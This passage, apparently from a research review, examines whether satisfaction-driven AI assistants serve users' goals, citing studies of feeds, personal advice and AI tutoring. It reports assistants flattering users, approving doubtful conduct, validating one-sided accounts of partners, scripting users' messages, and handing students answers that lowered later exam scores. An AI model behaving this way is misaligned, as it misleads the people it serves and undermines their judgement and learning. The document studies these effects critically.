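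Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which even active users would prefer the product not to exist. This can happen even when users have self-control. Each student might think carefully and rightly decide to open TikTok because everyone else is there. A person's considered choice to keep using a product therefore doesn't show that they endorse the situation that made it the best choice.

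### From feeds to assistants

Session length is also hard to interpret for assistants. If the Spanish learner exchanges nine messages with an assistant instead of five, the lesson may have been unusually good, or the assistant may have ended each reply with another easy offer. Return visits are just as ambiguous. OpenAI was in the party host's position when it released the flattering HH version of ChatGPT, which people had liked and come back to.

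An assistant, however, has better evidence than a feed about what people want. A feed has to infer the learner's interest in Spanish from the videos they linger on, whereas an assistant can read "I want to be able to talk to my partner's mother" in the first message. Many requests also have a natural end. Someone who wants a word translated is done once they have it, so a company could treat a long conversation as a possible sign that the assistant is failing. But people also type passing wants. A learner who writes "Just translate this for me" has made a clear request without mentioning that they want to talk to their partner's mother.

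Users can also ask an assistant to disagree with them. Milli and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to get better recommendations even when a platform gave them controls. With an assistant, a Spanish learner can write "correct every mistake, even if I sound tired", and repeat the request if the assistant starts letting mistakes pass. But this helps only people who think to ask, and a learner who believes their Spanish is already excellent has no reason to ask for corrections.

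Charging users may help too, because people would pay less for recommendations that they enjoyed but didn't think worth their time. A company that relies on subscriptions therefore has some reason to care whether users think its product is worth their time. Social traps could weaken that reason. If everyone in an office uses an assistant to write polished emails, a person who would rather write their own may pay for one to avoid looking careless. It is an open question whether many people are in that position, and the experiments on TikTok and Instagram can't settle it.

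The evidence on political anger transfers least well to AI assistants. Angry posts do well in a feed because people argue with them, and arguing counts as engagement. Users would give a thumbs-down to an assistant that insulted them. The echo chamber that Milli and colleagues found is a closer parallel, because it appeared when posts were ranked by what people said they wanted, and much of an assistant's training relies on stated approval. A feed may still include posts from a friend with different politics, but a conversation with an assistant includes other people's views only if the user asks for them or the assistant raises them.

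## How do agreeable assistants affect users' judgement and actions?

When someone tells an assistant about a quarrel, the other person's view is the one most likely to be missing. Suppose the Spanish learner skips a birthday lunch for their partner's mother because a whole afternoon of Spanish is exhausting, and the mother is hurt. The learner asks an assistant whether they did anything wrong. It could reply that rest matters and they owe nobody an apology, or it could ask how the mother might have seen their absence. The learner would probably enjoy the first reply more. Researchers have begun to test how such replies affect people and to count how often people ask for them.

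### How often assistants take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared advice from 11 language models with advice from humans. They collected 3,027 questions about personal and social problems, each with an answer from a professional columnist or a top-voted Reddit comment. They had each model answer the same questions, and used another model to judge whether each answer explicitly approved or disapproved of what the person had done or planned to do.

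Their headline result is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", a gap measured in percentage points. Of the human answers that took a clear position, 39% approved. The first version of the paper, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, gives approval rates for each model that range from 77% to 94% and average 87%, about 48 points above the human rate. The models therefore approved more than twice as often as people did, whereas a 49% relative increase would put their rate at only about 58%.

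Most answers took no clear position, though. Across all answers, GPT-4o explicitly approved in 19% and people in 12%, a smaller difference. They differed much more in how often they disapproved, which people did in 19% of their answers and GPT-4o in 2%. The human advisers may also have been blunter than most friends would be, since they were columnists and strangers whose comments other strangers had voted for.

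Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 Reddit posts in which someone asked whether they were in the wrong and the top comment said they were. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. One poster had found no bins in a park and left their rubbish bags on a tree branch. The top comment explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home if a park has no bins, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". A third set contained statements about lying, forging a signature and other doubtful conduct, and the models approved in 47% of the answers that took a position. The rate was 22% for a Qwen model and 71% for a DeepSeek model.

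The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, on models that companies have since replaced. The rates may be quite different for the assistants people use now, but people's reactions to agreement are less likely to have changed.

### What one conversation can do

In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma posted on Reddit, where users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In one dilemma, a man tells his parents about his wife's pregnancy while the family is at his brother's house for Christmas, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In a third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with an assistant instructed to either approve or disapprove of what they had done.

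Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows the average rating from participants the assistant agreed with minus the average from those it disagreed with.

| | First imagined experiment | Second imagined experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
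| Being in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants in the imagined dilemmas also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disagreeing reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one.

People rated the agreeing replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted the assistant more, and were about 13% more inclined to bring it similar questions again. The paper's title calls this dependence, which is a strong word for an intention stated after one conversation.

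The reply swayed people's judgement of the conflict equally whether its tone was warm and chatty or flat and mechanical. People thought less of the advice when they were told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much. So knowing that they are talking to software may not protect users. The agreeing replies were less likely to discuss the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their influence.

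These experiments can't show how much of the difference comes from agreement, because the other assistant was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Agreement may have made people surer of themselves, disapproval may have made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

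*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a later experiment with 1,099 people that did include a neutral assistant. After one conversation, people who talked to an agreeing assistant did not blame the other person more than people who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. Blame and perspective-taking differ from willingness to apologize, so this doesn't refute the earlier result. But it makes it more plausible that much of the gap in that result came from the assistant that told people off.

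We also don't know who was at fault in the real conflicts. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose kinds of dispute in which either side could have a reasonable case, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. A person who feels less need to apologize after such a dispute might be stubborn, or might have stopped apologizing for something that wasn't their fault. The imagined dilemmas at least have a crowd's verdict for comparison.

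The imagined dilemmas support the claim of poor service. Someone who asks whether they are in the wrong presumably wants to know, yet participants gave higher ratings to the replies that led them away from the crowd's verdict. The evidence for displacement is weaker. We can imagine the learner still wanting a place at the family's table, but waiting for the mother to apologize instead of ringing her. To show that this happens, the researchers would have had to ask participants how much they wanted the relationship and then find out whether they made the call. The evidence for erosion is weaker still, because a change in someone's judgement about one quarrel isn't a change in the ends they hold.

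### What the ordinary chatbot does

In an experiment by Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, 438 participants each chose a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated what they thought, one challenged it, and one was an ordinary, popular chatbot with no special instructions. According to *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on the experiment, people enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking more fully. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

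Hall and Hart interpret the longer replies as a sign that people were thinking harder. That may be right, but people who are contradicted have to explain themselves, and they can defend their position at length without reconsidering it. People can also feel they have learned something when they haven't. The result supports the view that agreeable assistants poorly serve people who want to understand their problem better, though perhaps not those who only want to vent.

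In an experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang (2025) separately varied whether an assistant paid compliments and whether it moved its position towards the user's. People trusted the assistant less when it did both. Flattery seems to work less well when people notice it, which fits how quickly users complained about ChatGPT's April 2025 update.

Users often don't recognize an assistant's agreeableness as bias. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes three experiments in which participants regarded agreeing chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased. The agreeing chatbots also raised people's opinion of themselves relative to the average person. Users who mistake agreement for impartiality will think they have already had a second opinion.

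### What people ask Claude for

Experiments show how an agreeing assistant can affect recruited participants. For evidence from ordinary use, we can return to the 1.5 million conversations with Claude that Sharma and colleagues analysed. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

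Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what somebody's values are, so they mostly measured the *potential* for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions, meaning that the conversation could lead to them. The potential for distorted beliefs is severe when, for example, the assistant confirms a delusion. For value judgements, it is severe when a user systematically hands over moral questions, and for actions, when a user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. Disempowerment potential is not harm in itself. By the same definition, a visit to the doctor has it, because the doctor knows more than the patient and controls the prescriptions.

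One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but with only four levels, it could still have confused moderate with severe quite often.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the three severe kinds, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software. These rates can't be compared with the 0.076%, because they include moderate cases and all three kinds of potential.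 Software made up around 40% of all use, so an average over all of Claude's conversations obscures how much higher the rates are for topics such as relationships.

Claude most often put users' beliefs at risk by validating what they already thought, most commonly about what someone else was thinking or feeling. It seldom invented things. In some long conversations about romantic relationships, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, after hearing only one side. In others, it wrote every message to a love interest, including the emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before sending it.

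Users generally asked for this kind of response, with questions like "am I wrong?" or "what should I say?", and seldom objected to the answers. Conversations tended to escalate when beliefs were at risk, with users building on each confirmation. Most conversations stayed level when value judgements or actions were at risk, as users came back for a verdict or a script at each new step.

This is good evidence that people ask assistants the kind of question on which Cheng and colleagues found that agreement had the most influence. It is also evidence that assistants sometimes serve users poorly. In 0.048% of the December conversations, the classifiers found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, and some of these users went on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. The people who regretted sending messages that Claude had written still come closest to displacement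 in this study.

Reading conversations one at a time can miss dependence that is spread across many chats. The learner who asks for fifty messages in one long chat will look dependent, but if the learner asks for one message a day for a year, the chats will look like small requests from many different people, and each might be rated "mild" or "none". Slow displacement would mostly look like the second case. A transcript also can't show what the learner would have written without help, or whether the family noticed any difference.

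To look further back, the researchers used their separate set of user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the rise was gradual and has other possible explanations. People may have become more willing to confide in an assistant. Or, as the models made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have left ratings to complain about them, so personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated.

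### Which conversations users rated highly

Sharma and colleagues used the same rated conversations to examine whether users dislike conversations that put them at risk. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the average for all rated conversations.

| | Conversations that could lead to it | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
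| Value judgements that aren't the user's own | Above average | Below average |
| Actions against the user's values | Above average | Below average |

The left-hand column is what we would expect if people enjoy having an assistant confirm their suspicions, judge their relatives and write their difficult messages. The pattern held in every subject area, so it isn't just that people rate relationship advice more generously than code. But each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer.

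The right-hand column is less reassuring than it looks, because ratings fell only where users had noticed the harm. In the bottom two rows, the classifiers relied largely on expressions of regret, and a person who has just written "I regretted it instantly" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Anyone who acted against their values without noticing would have no reason to give a bad rating, and the classifiers would probably have counted that conversation only in the left-hand column.

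If a company trained an assistant on these ratings, each time the learner accepted a ready-made message to the partner's mother, the training would tend to make the assistant write more of them. It would discourage them only if the learner later felt that the message had been false, returned to the same conversation and said so.

Companies don't normally train on raw ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that might lead an assistant to disempower the user, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then produced 32 answers to the last message in each. The researchers selected the answer the preference model scored highest from among a growing number of these answers, which has a similar effect to training harder on the model's scores.

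Having the preference model choose from more answers neither substantially raised nor clearly lowered the share of chosen answers that supported disempowerment. The share could have changed, because an artificial selector that always picked such answers raised it and one that always avoided them lowered it. On these prompts, then, the preference model's choices depended little on whether an answer supported disempowerment.

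This result is better than we might expect from the thumbs ratings, but worse than a company would want from a model trained partly to be harmless. It is evidence against the claim that any training on preferences makes an assistant take over its users' decisions. But the prompts were artificial, and the model that sorted the answers was noisy. Its classifications sometimes changed because "but you know best" had been added to an answer. The test also chose among answers from a finished assistant that had already been through its own training.

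### Three weeks of agreement

Almost all the evidence so far concerns single conversations. The longest test of agreement itself is in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by researchers at Oxford, Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeing, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which people might be about to do something unwise, so that agreement would matter.

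Compared with people who used the neutral assistant, people who used the agreeing one found it more helpful, felt better after talking to it and had stronger intentions to act on its advice. They also felt more understood, and increasingly so over the three weeks, even though the assistant had no memory between conversations. In an analysis of the advice, the agreeing assistant's was more self-centred and less considerate of others.

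People with the agreeable assistant still preferred to ask friends and family for personal advice, but their preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than that of people with the neutral assistant. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives. The researchers attribute much of that to people feeling nearly as well understood by the assistant as by the people they knew.

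Several harms we might have feared did not appear. People with the agreeing assistant spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one and were no less intellectually humble. They also did not rate themselves more highly relative to the average person, which is at odds with the experiments Hedrih describes. Their emotional well-being did not differ from that of people with the neutral or the challenging assistant.

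The shorter experiments in the same paper come closest to measuring displacement. In one, 228 people said what kind of support they wanted from an AI or from someone close to them. They wanted understanding and recognition much more from people than from an AI. In another, 592 people discussed a personal problem with an agreeing or a neutral assistant, then thought about taking it to a friend, partner or relative. Those who used the agreeing assistant expected to need more effort to make that person understand than those who used the neutral one (by 0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26).

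The learner might likewise want the partner's understanding about the missed lunch, get the assistant's instead and feel no need to raise the subject at home. That would be displacement, because the assistant would be an easier substitute for something the learner still wanted from a person. However, the differences are small and concern what people expected to happen. People in the three-week trial did not withdraw from others, although they had the chance to.

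When 500 people tried all three kinds of assistant for a few minutes each, without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeing one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that let users pick an assistant would therefore learn a good deal about which one they enjoyed talking to. But nearly half preferred one of the others, so an assistant that flatters everybody would go against many users' wishes.

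### Advice, attachment and well-being

A 2025 randomized trial by Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily follow personal advice from AI. This helps address a weakness of the experiments on conflict, which measured only what people intended to do. If people readily follow advice, a reply that discourages the learner from apologizing may well mean that the mother never gets an apology.

Another randomized trial that year, by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, studied relationships between people and AI and found that the effects depended on the dose and length of exposure. Sharma and colleagues report that neither trial found a discernible long-term benefit to people's psychological or social health. Including the three-week trial, three studies have now found that talking to an assistant about personal matters left well-being roughly unchanged. The assistants served people who hoped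 to feel better somewhat poorly, but this isn't evidence that they made those people worse off. A person can also get good advice about a job without becoming happier within a month.

Some people become attached to AI assistants. In the Claude conversations with moderate or severe signs of attachment, the assistant most often served as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner. Some users kept "memory files" to preserve the same partner between conversations, and were distressed at the thought of losing it. Transcripts can't show whether these people gave up on human company because of Claude or turned to Claude because they had none. The same uncertainty applies to the conversations that suggested heavy reliance. In about a quarter of those, the user seemed to have no other support left.

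### Agreement and training

None of these studies followed people's values over time, so none could have detected whether those values eroded. The three-week trial came closest because participants answered questions before and after it, but those questions were about humility, self-regard and feeling understood, and the weekly ones were about where they would go for advice. Where to go for advice is a choice of means, and someone who starts asking an assistant instead of their sister may care about the sister as much as ever.

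The experiments also tested agreement rather than the training that might produce it. In the three-week trial and the conversations about real conflicts, the researchers instructed an assistant to be agreeable. Some evidence suggests that commercial assistants behave similarly without such instructions. Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations their participants had, and both models approved of users' actions about as often as the assistant instructed to agree. Hall and Hart found that an ordinary chatbot affected people in much the same way as a validating one.

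But an ordinary assistant might be agreeable for several reasons. In the small open models that Yang and colleagues examined, most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. It may also be fairly easy to remove. Lee mentions a Georgia Tech simulation in which an instruction not to simply agree cut the number of replies that went along with a delusion by 73.8%. If one instruction can do that, an assistant's agreeableness depends a good deal on what its maker decides to ship, and ratings can affect that decision even when they aren't used in training.

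Testing the whole chain would take two copies of one model, one trained further on users' ratings and the other on something else, such as whether advice still looked good a month later. Researchers would randomly assign people to use one of the copies for long enough that a missed lunch could become a habit. An AI company could run this experiment more easily than anyone else because it already has the models, the ratings and the users.

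## Does convenience displace the goal of learning?

Learning is a good place to compare what people like with what serves them, because people who take a course have usually said what they want from it, and a test without the assistant shows how far they have got. An outsider can find out whether the Spanish learner can hold a conversation much more easily than whether they owed anyone an apology for missing the lunch.

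Learning is also hard to judge from satisfaction signals, because the effort that helps can feel like failure. A learner who spends an unpleasant minute searching for the right verb, and still gets it wrong, may well remember it next time. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call such obstacles "desirable difficulties", and an assistant can remove nearly all of them.

### When learning feels like failing

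In 2019 Louis Deslauriers and colleagues compared two ways of teaching introductory physics at Harvard. Students either listened to a polished lecture or worked on the same material in small groups, then switched methods for another topic. They scored higher on a test after the group work but felt they had learned less. The researchers think students took the extra mental effort as a sign that they were learning badly.

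The experiment didn't involve AI, but it is relevant to any system that learns from satisfaction. An instructor who chose a teaching method by asking students how much they had learned would have picked the lecture. Better wording would not have solved the problem, because the question already asked about learning rather than enjoyment, and the students would have answered it honestly.

Other studies of active teaching have mixed results. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 77% of students in classes with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot. But these were different classes, and the students may have differed too. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* describes a randomized trial in which students felt they learned more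 from the active sessions. One possible reason is that medical students, who already have a degree, are better at judging their own learning. If so, beginners' ratings are the least reliable, and beginners are the people most likely to ask an assistant about *soy aburrido*.

### With the assistant and without it

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), reports the best-known experiment on assistants and learning. Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised mathematics with either their usual materials alone, a plain chatbot running GPT-4, or a tutor built on the same model and instructed to give hints instead of answers. Everyone then took an exam without help.

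During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had never had AI, while those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, suggest that some students may have lost interest in the tutor once they realized it wouldn't give them the answers.

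Students who used the plain chatbot didn't realise they had learned less, and those who used the tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. The school would not have detected the plain chatbot's harm from practice scores or a survey. The results are strong evidence that the plain chatbot poorly served anyone who was practising in order to learn. Since both versions ran on GPT-4, they also show that the same trained model can harm learning or leave it unharmed, depending on its instructions.

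Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test with adults. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

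The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. All of them finished, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. They were not significantly faster, though, because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The difference in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how.

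Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
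| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the programmers without AI averaged 67%. So the seven people who asked only about concepts learned about as much as people who had no assistant. The two who had it write code and then asked about the result did even better, though we can't conclude much from two people. The programmers also weren't assigned these habits, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with, and might have done well under any conditions.

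Other experiments also find that the effect depends on how people use the assistant, but they disagree about the average effect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. In trials with 1,222 participants in total, assistance improved people's work while they had it but harmed their unassisted work afterwards, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. But in a study of 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. Those who had used the assistant to produce text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

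### Why the classroom trials disagree

Hour-long experiments can't show what happens over a school year. Results from longer trials reported in 2026 ranged from sizeable gains to sizeable losses.

| Trial | How students got the AI | Compared with | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, eight weeks | In pairs, in lessons that teachers planned | Usual mathematics lessons | Test scores +0.26 |
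| Tennessee, two years | One click away during supervised practice | Other remedial practice, often with software | Test scores +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| University of Maryland, one semester | Through the course website | The same courses without it | Final grades −0.37 |
| 19 universities, three semesters | In tools that each instructor designed | Classes that had to wait a term | Exam scores +0.26 to +0.32 |

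*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI, describes a trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Teachers introduced each topic, had pairs of students work on it with Gemini, led a discussion and summed up. The gain would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and students who started out stronger gained more. Students sought direct answers in only 5% of conversations, and 2.1% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution.

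Students would find it hard to hand over all of their thinking in such a lesson, because they share a screen with a partner and a class discussion follows. But the pair work and discussion also make it hard to say how much of the gain came from Gemini. Teachers in the comparison classes had the same training, which rules out the training itself as the cause, but their students may not have had the same mix of pair work and discussion.

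In the Tennessee trial, students had to seek help themselves, and they usually didn't when they made mistakes. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied students in 18 middle schools who used the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The tutor withheld answers, as many educators would want, but it was easy to ignore. Although 96% of students tried it, the typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercises in which they had made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

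The gains were about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. Halfway through the second year, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but students didn't write to it more often. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that a keen student could use the technology as a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way". So the small effect in Tennessee is weak evidence of how well the tutor teaches students who write to it.

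Students at the University of Maryland may have used an AI tutor in place of the course. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues followed 2,379 students. Access to the tutor reduced their participation in online activities, such as quizzes, discussions and assignments, by 0.90 standard deviations. Some of this drop is harmless, since a student can ask the tutor for a deadline instead of looking it up, but skipping quizzes is more concerning. About 74% of requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

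This is the closest these trials come to showing displacement on a large scale, but it doesn't fit the pattern in Turkey, where AI improved practice scores and lowered exam scores, because homework scores in Maryland didn't rise. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, also reports that 15 of the 30 instructors had the tutor in their classes, so a few unusual courses could have affected the result. Across all the courses, including those without an exact match, the estimated loss was 0.29 standard deviations, and the evidence for it was weaker.

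Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, attribute the differences to teachers' control. They encouraged instructors to build whatever they thought would help their own classes, such as coaches that asked questions or simulated clients for students to interview, and measured learning with exams in which students couldn't use AI. But Maryland's instructors also had some control, since they picked the tutor's course materials and could choose whether it taught directly or coached. Li and colleagues had too few classes to tell which of the instructors' many designs worked.

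Making an AI assistant less convenient doesn't always improve learning. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of 334 university students unrestricted access to an AI tutor and required others to read on their own first. Both kinds of access raised scores, and unrestricted access raised them more. The students were preparing for an exam with rewards for good results, which may have motivated them to use the tutor well.

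Researchers have to randomize the design to get better evidence about it. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues did this with more than 6,000 middle-school students, some of whom had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. Under that rule, help with one answer is of little use because the student still has to solve the next question. Students with AI worked more slowly but recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. A week later, among students under the rule, those with AI scored about three percentage points higher on the first type of question they had practised. The gain was small and only marginally significant, and the rule by itself produced no clear gain.

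Student satisfaction was a poor guide to learning. In the trial by Li and colleagues, exam scores rose while course evaluations stayed about the same (an estimated change of −0.1 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero). A university that kept only the tools that raised its evaluations would have had no reason to keep these. Yet when the researchers asked students about the tools directly, 16 times as many said the tools had improved the course as said they had made it worse. In Sierra Leone, teachers described students rushing to class to use Gemini. Ratings are an unreliable measure of learning because people can enjoy an assistant whether or not it teaches them well.

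### A lost skill and a lost end

A low quiz score shows that someone didn't acquire a skill, but whether they lost anything they cared about depends on what they wanted. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as possible and paid each a flat $150. The four who had the assistant write everything finished sooner, on average, than any other group in the table. The assistant served them well in the task they had agreed to do, and someone who wanted only working code lost nothing by not learning Trio.

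A junior programmer who took a job to become good at it might use the assistant in the same way. The transcript and the quiz score could be identical, but this person would have lost something they wanted. The assistant served them poorly if they believed they were learning. If they knew they weren't, and kept handing over the work because it was easier, convenience displaced the goal. The four people who began by asking questions and ended by delegating look like an example of this, but they were working under time pressure and may never have wanted to learn Trio.

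Some skills matter to people who don't value them for their own sake. A programmer may not care about understanding code but still want to know when it is wrong. Losing the skill would defeat that goal, and the assistant users in Shen and Tamkin's study were worst at finding errors. How much this matters depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes that its user would need to catch, which is likely to change as models improve. However, even a perfect translator wouldn't satisfy the learner who wants to talk with their partner's family.

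None of these trials shows that the wish to learn weakened. The closest evidence is an experiment by Fan and colleagues with 117 people, which the review of skill formation also covers. Participants who used ChatGPT wrote better essays, but it had no detectable effect on how much they learned or on their interest in the work for its own sake (intrinsic motivation). They also checked their own progress less, which the researchers call "metacognitive laziness". A single experiment this small could easily miss a slow loss of interest.

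Convenience might even protect the wish to learn. In the survey of active teaching, students in classes with a lot of group activity were slightly less likely to say that the material was useful or important to learn (by 0.16 standard deviations). The survey can't show that harder lessons discouraged anyone, but difficulty can lead people to give up learning something, such as an instrument. Someone learning Spanish might quit in the second week if an assistant corrects every verb, but still be practising months later if it gives some undeserved praise.

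### The training signal

These studies vary whether people have an assistant, how it behaves, or when they can use it, but rarely the signal used to train the model. The plain chatbot in Turkey gave students answers that helped them during practice and hurt them later, but a model trained without any human ratings might also give answers when asked. So the trials show how convenience can harm learning, but not that optimizing for satisfaction produced the convenience.

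*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) comes closer to the question. It tested LearnLM, a model Google had trained further for teaching, with 165 students in five British secondary schools. Expert tutors checked the model's messages and could revise them. Oreopoulos and Low report that students in the AI sessions did at least as well as those with human tutors alone. But the trial didn't compare LearnLM with the same model trained to please, so it can't show what the extra training achieved.

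*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, to a human tutor, no tutor or one of several AI tutors. AI and human tutoring led to equivalent gains. The AI tutors' underlying models differ in so many ways that a better result from one wouldn't show which part of its training was responsible.

Two copies of one model could be compared, one trained on ratings and the other on later results. This would be easier for tutoring than for personal advice, because a test can measure what a student learned, while judging advice can require deciding who was right in a quarrel. The tutor trained on ratings might drift towards giving answers, but the students in Sierra Leone were enthusiastic about a tutor that mostly asked them questions, and they might well have rated it above one that gave answers.

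## Do users have settled ends, and who may judge them?

A test can show that someone's Spanish has got worse, but whether that is a loss depends on what they wanted. The learner has told us what they wanted, but real users often haven't told anyone, so when a critic says that an assistant is leading people away from their ends, it is fair to ask how the critic knows what those ends are. People may know their own ends best and show them by what they choose. They may also have no settled ends to be led away from, or their ends may be changing, as they often should.

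### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which it had found flattering users that spring, from ChatGPT. So many people protested that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days and soon afterwards made GPT-5 warmer. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. But ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% was still hundreds of thousands of people, and only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o.

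Someone who trusts revealed preference, like the party host with the chips, would say that these people showed what they wanted. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, points out that AI developers rely on the same idea when they infer from people's choices how a model should behave. Paying for an old model when a newer one is free is also better evidence of what someone wants than a thumbs-up. Overruling such a choice for the person's own good is paternalism, and an outsider rarely knows enough about someone's life to do it well.

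Many of these users also knew that ChatGPT was flattering them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users had tested ChatGPT by proposing business ideas they knew were weak or by pretending to be someone else. Others had asked a rival model the same question. After catching ChatGPT flattering them, some told it to challenge their reasoning, and others learned to skip the compliments.

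Others liked the agreement. A rough keyword count found positive feelings about it in about 10% of the discussions and serious concern in about 9.5%. The people who valued it were often dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation, and some said it had helped them recognize that they were being abused. One compared it to "unconditional positive regard", which the psychotherapist Carl Rogers thought essential to therapy. For someone who has just left a cruel partner, hearing that they did well to leave may serve a lasting end, so we shouldn't assume that the wish for approval is always temporary.

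But choices show what people want given what they believe. One user in the same study was sure that a project would succeed because ChatGPT had praised it. After learning that ChatGPT praised nearly everything, they lost all motivation and gave up the project. Until then, their choices would have looked like those of a satisfied customer. People who never notice the flattery don't post about it, so a forum can't show how many of them there are.

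The worry about paternalism also applies to fewer decisions than it seems to. Taking away a model people have chosen overrides them, and OpenAI respected its users more when it offered GPT-4o as an option. But a company that stops rewarding its model for thumbs-up ratings overrides nobody, because the Spanish learner can still ask for encouragement.

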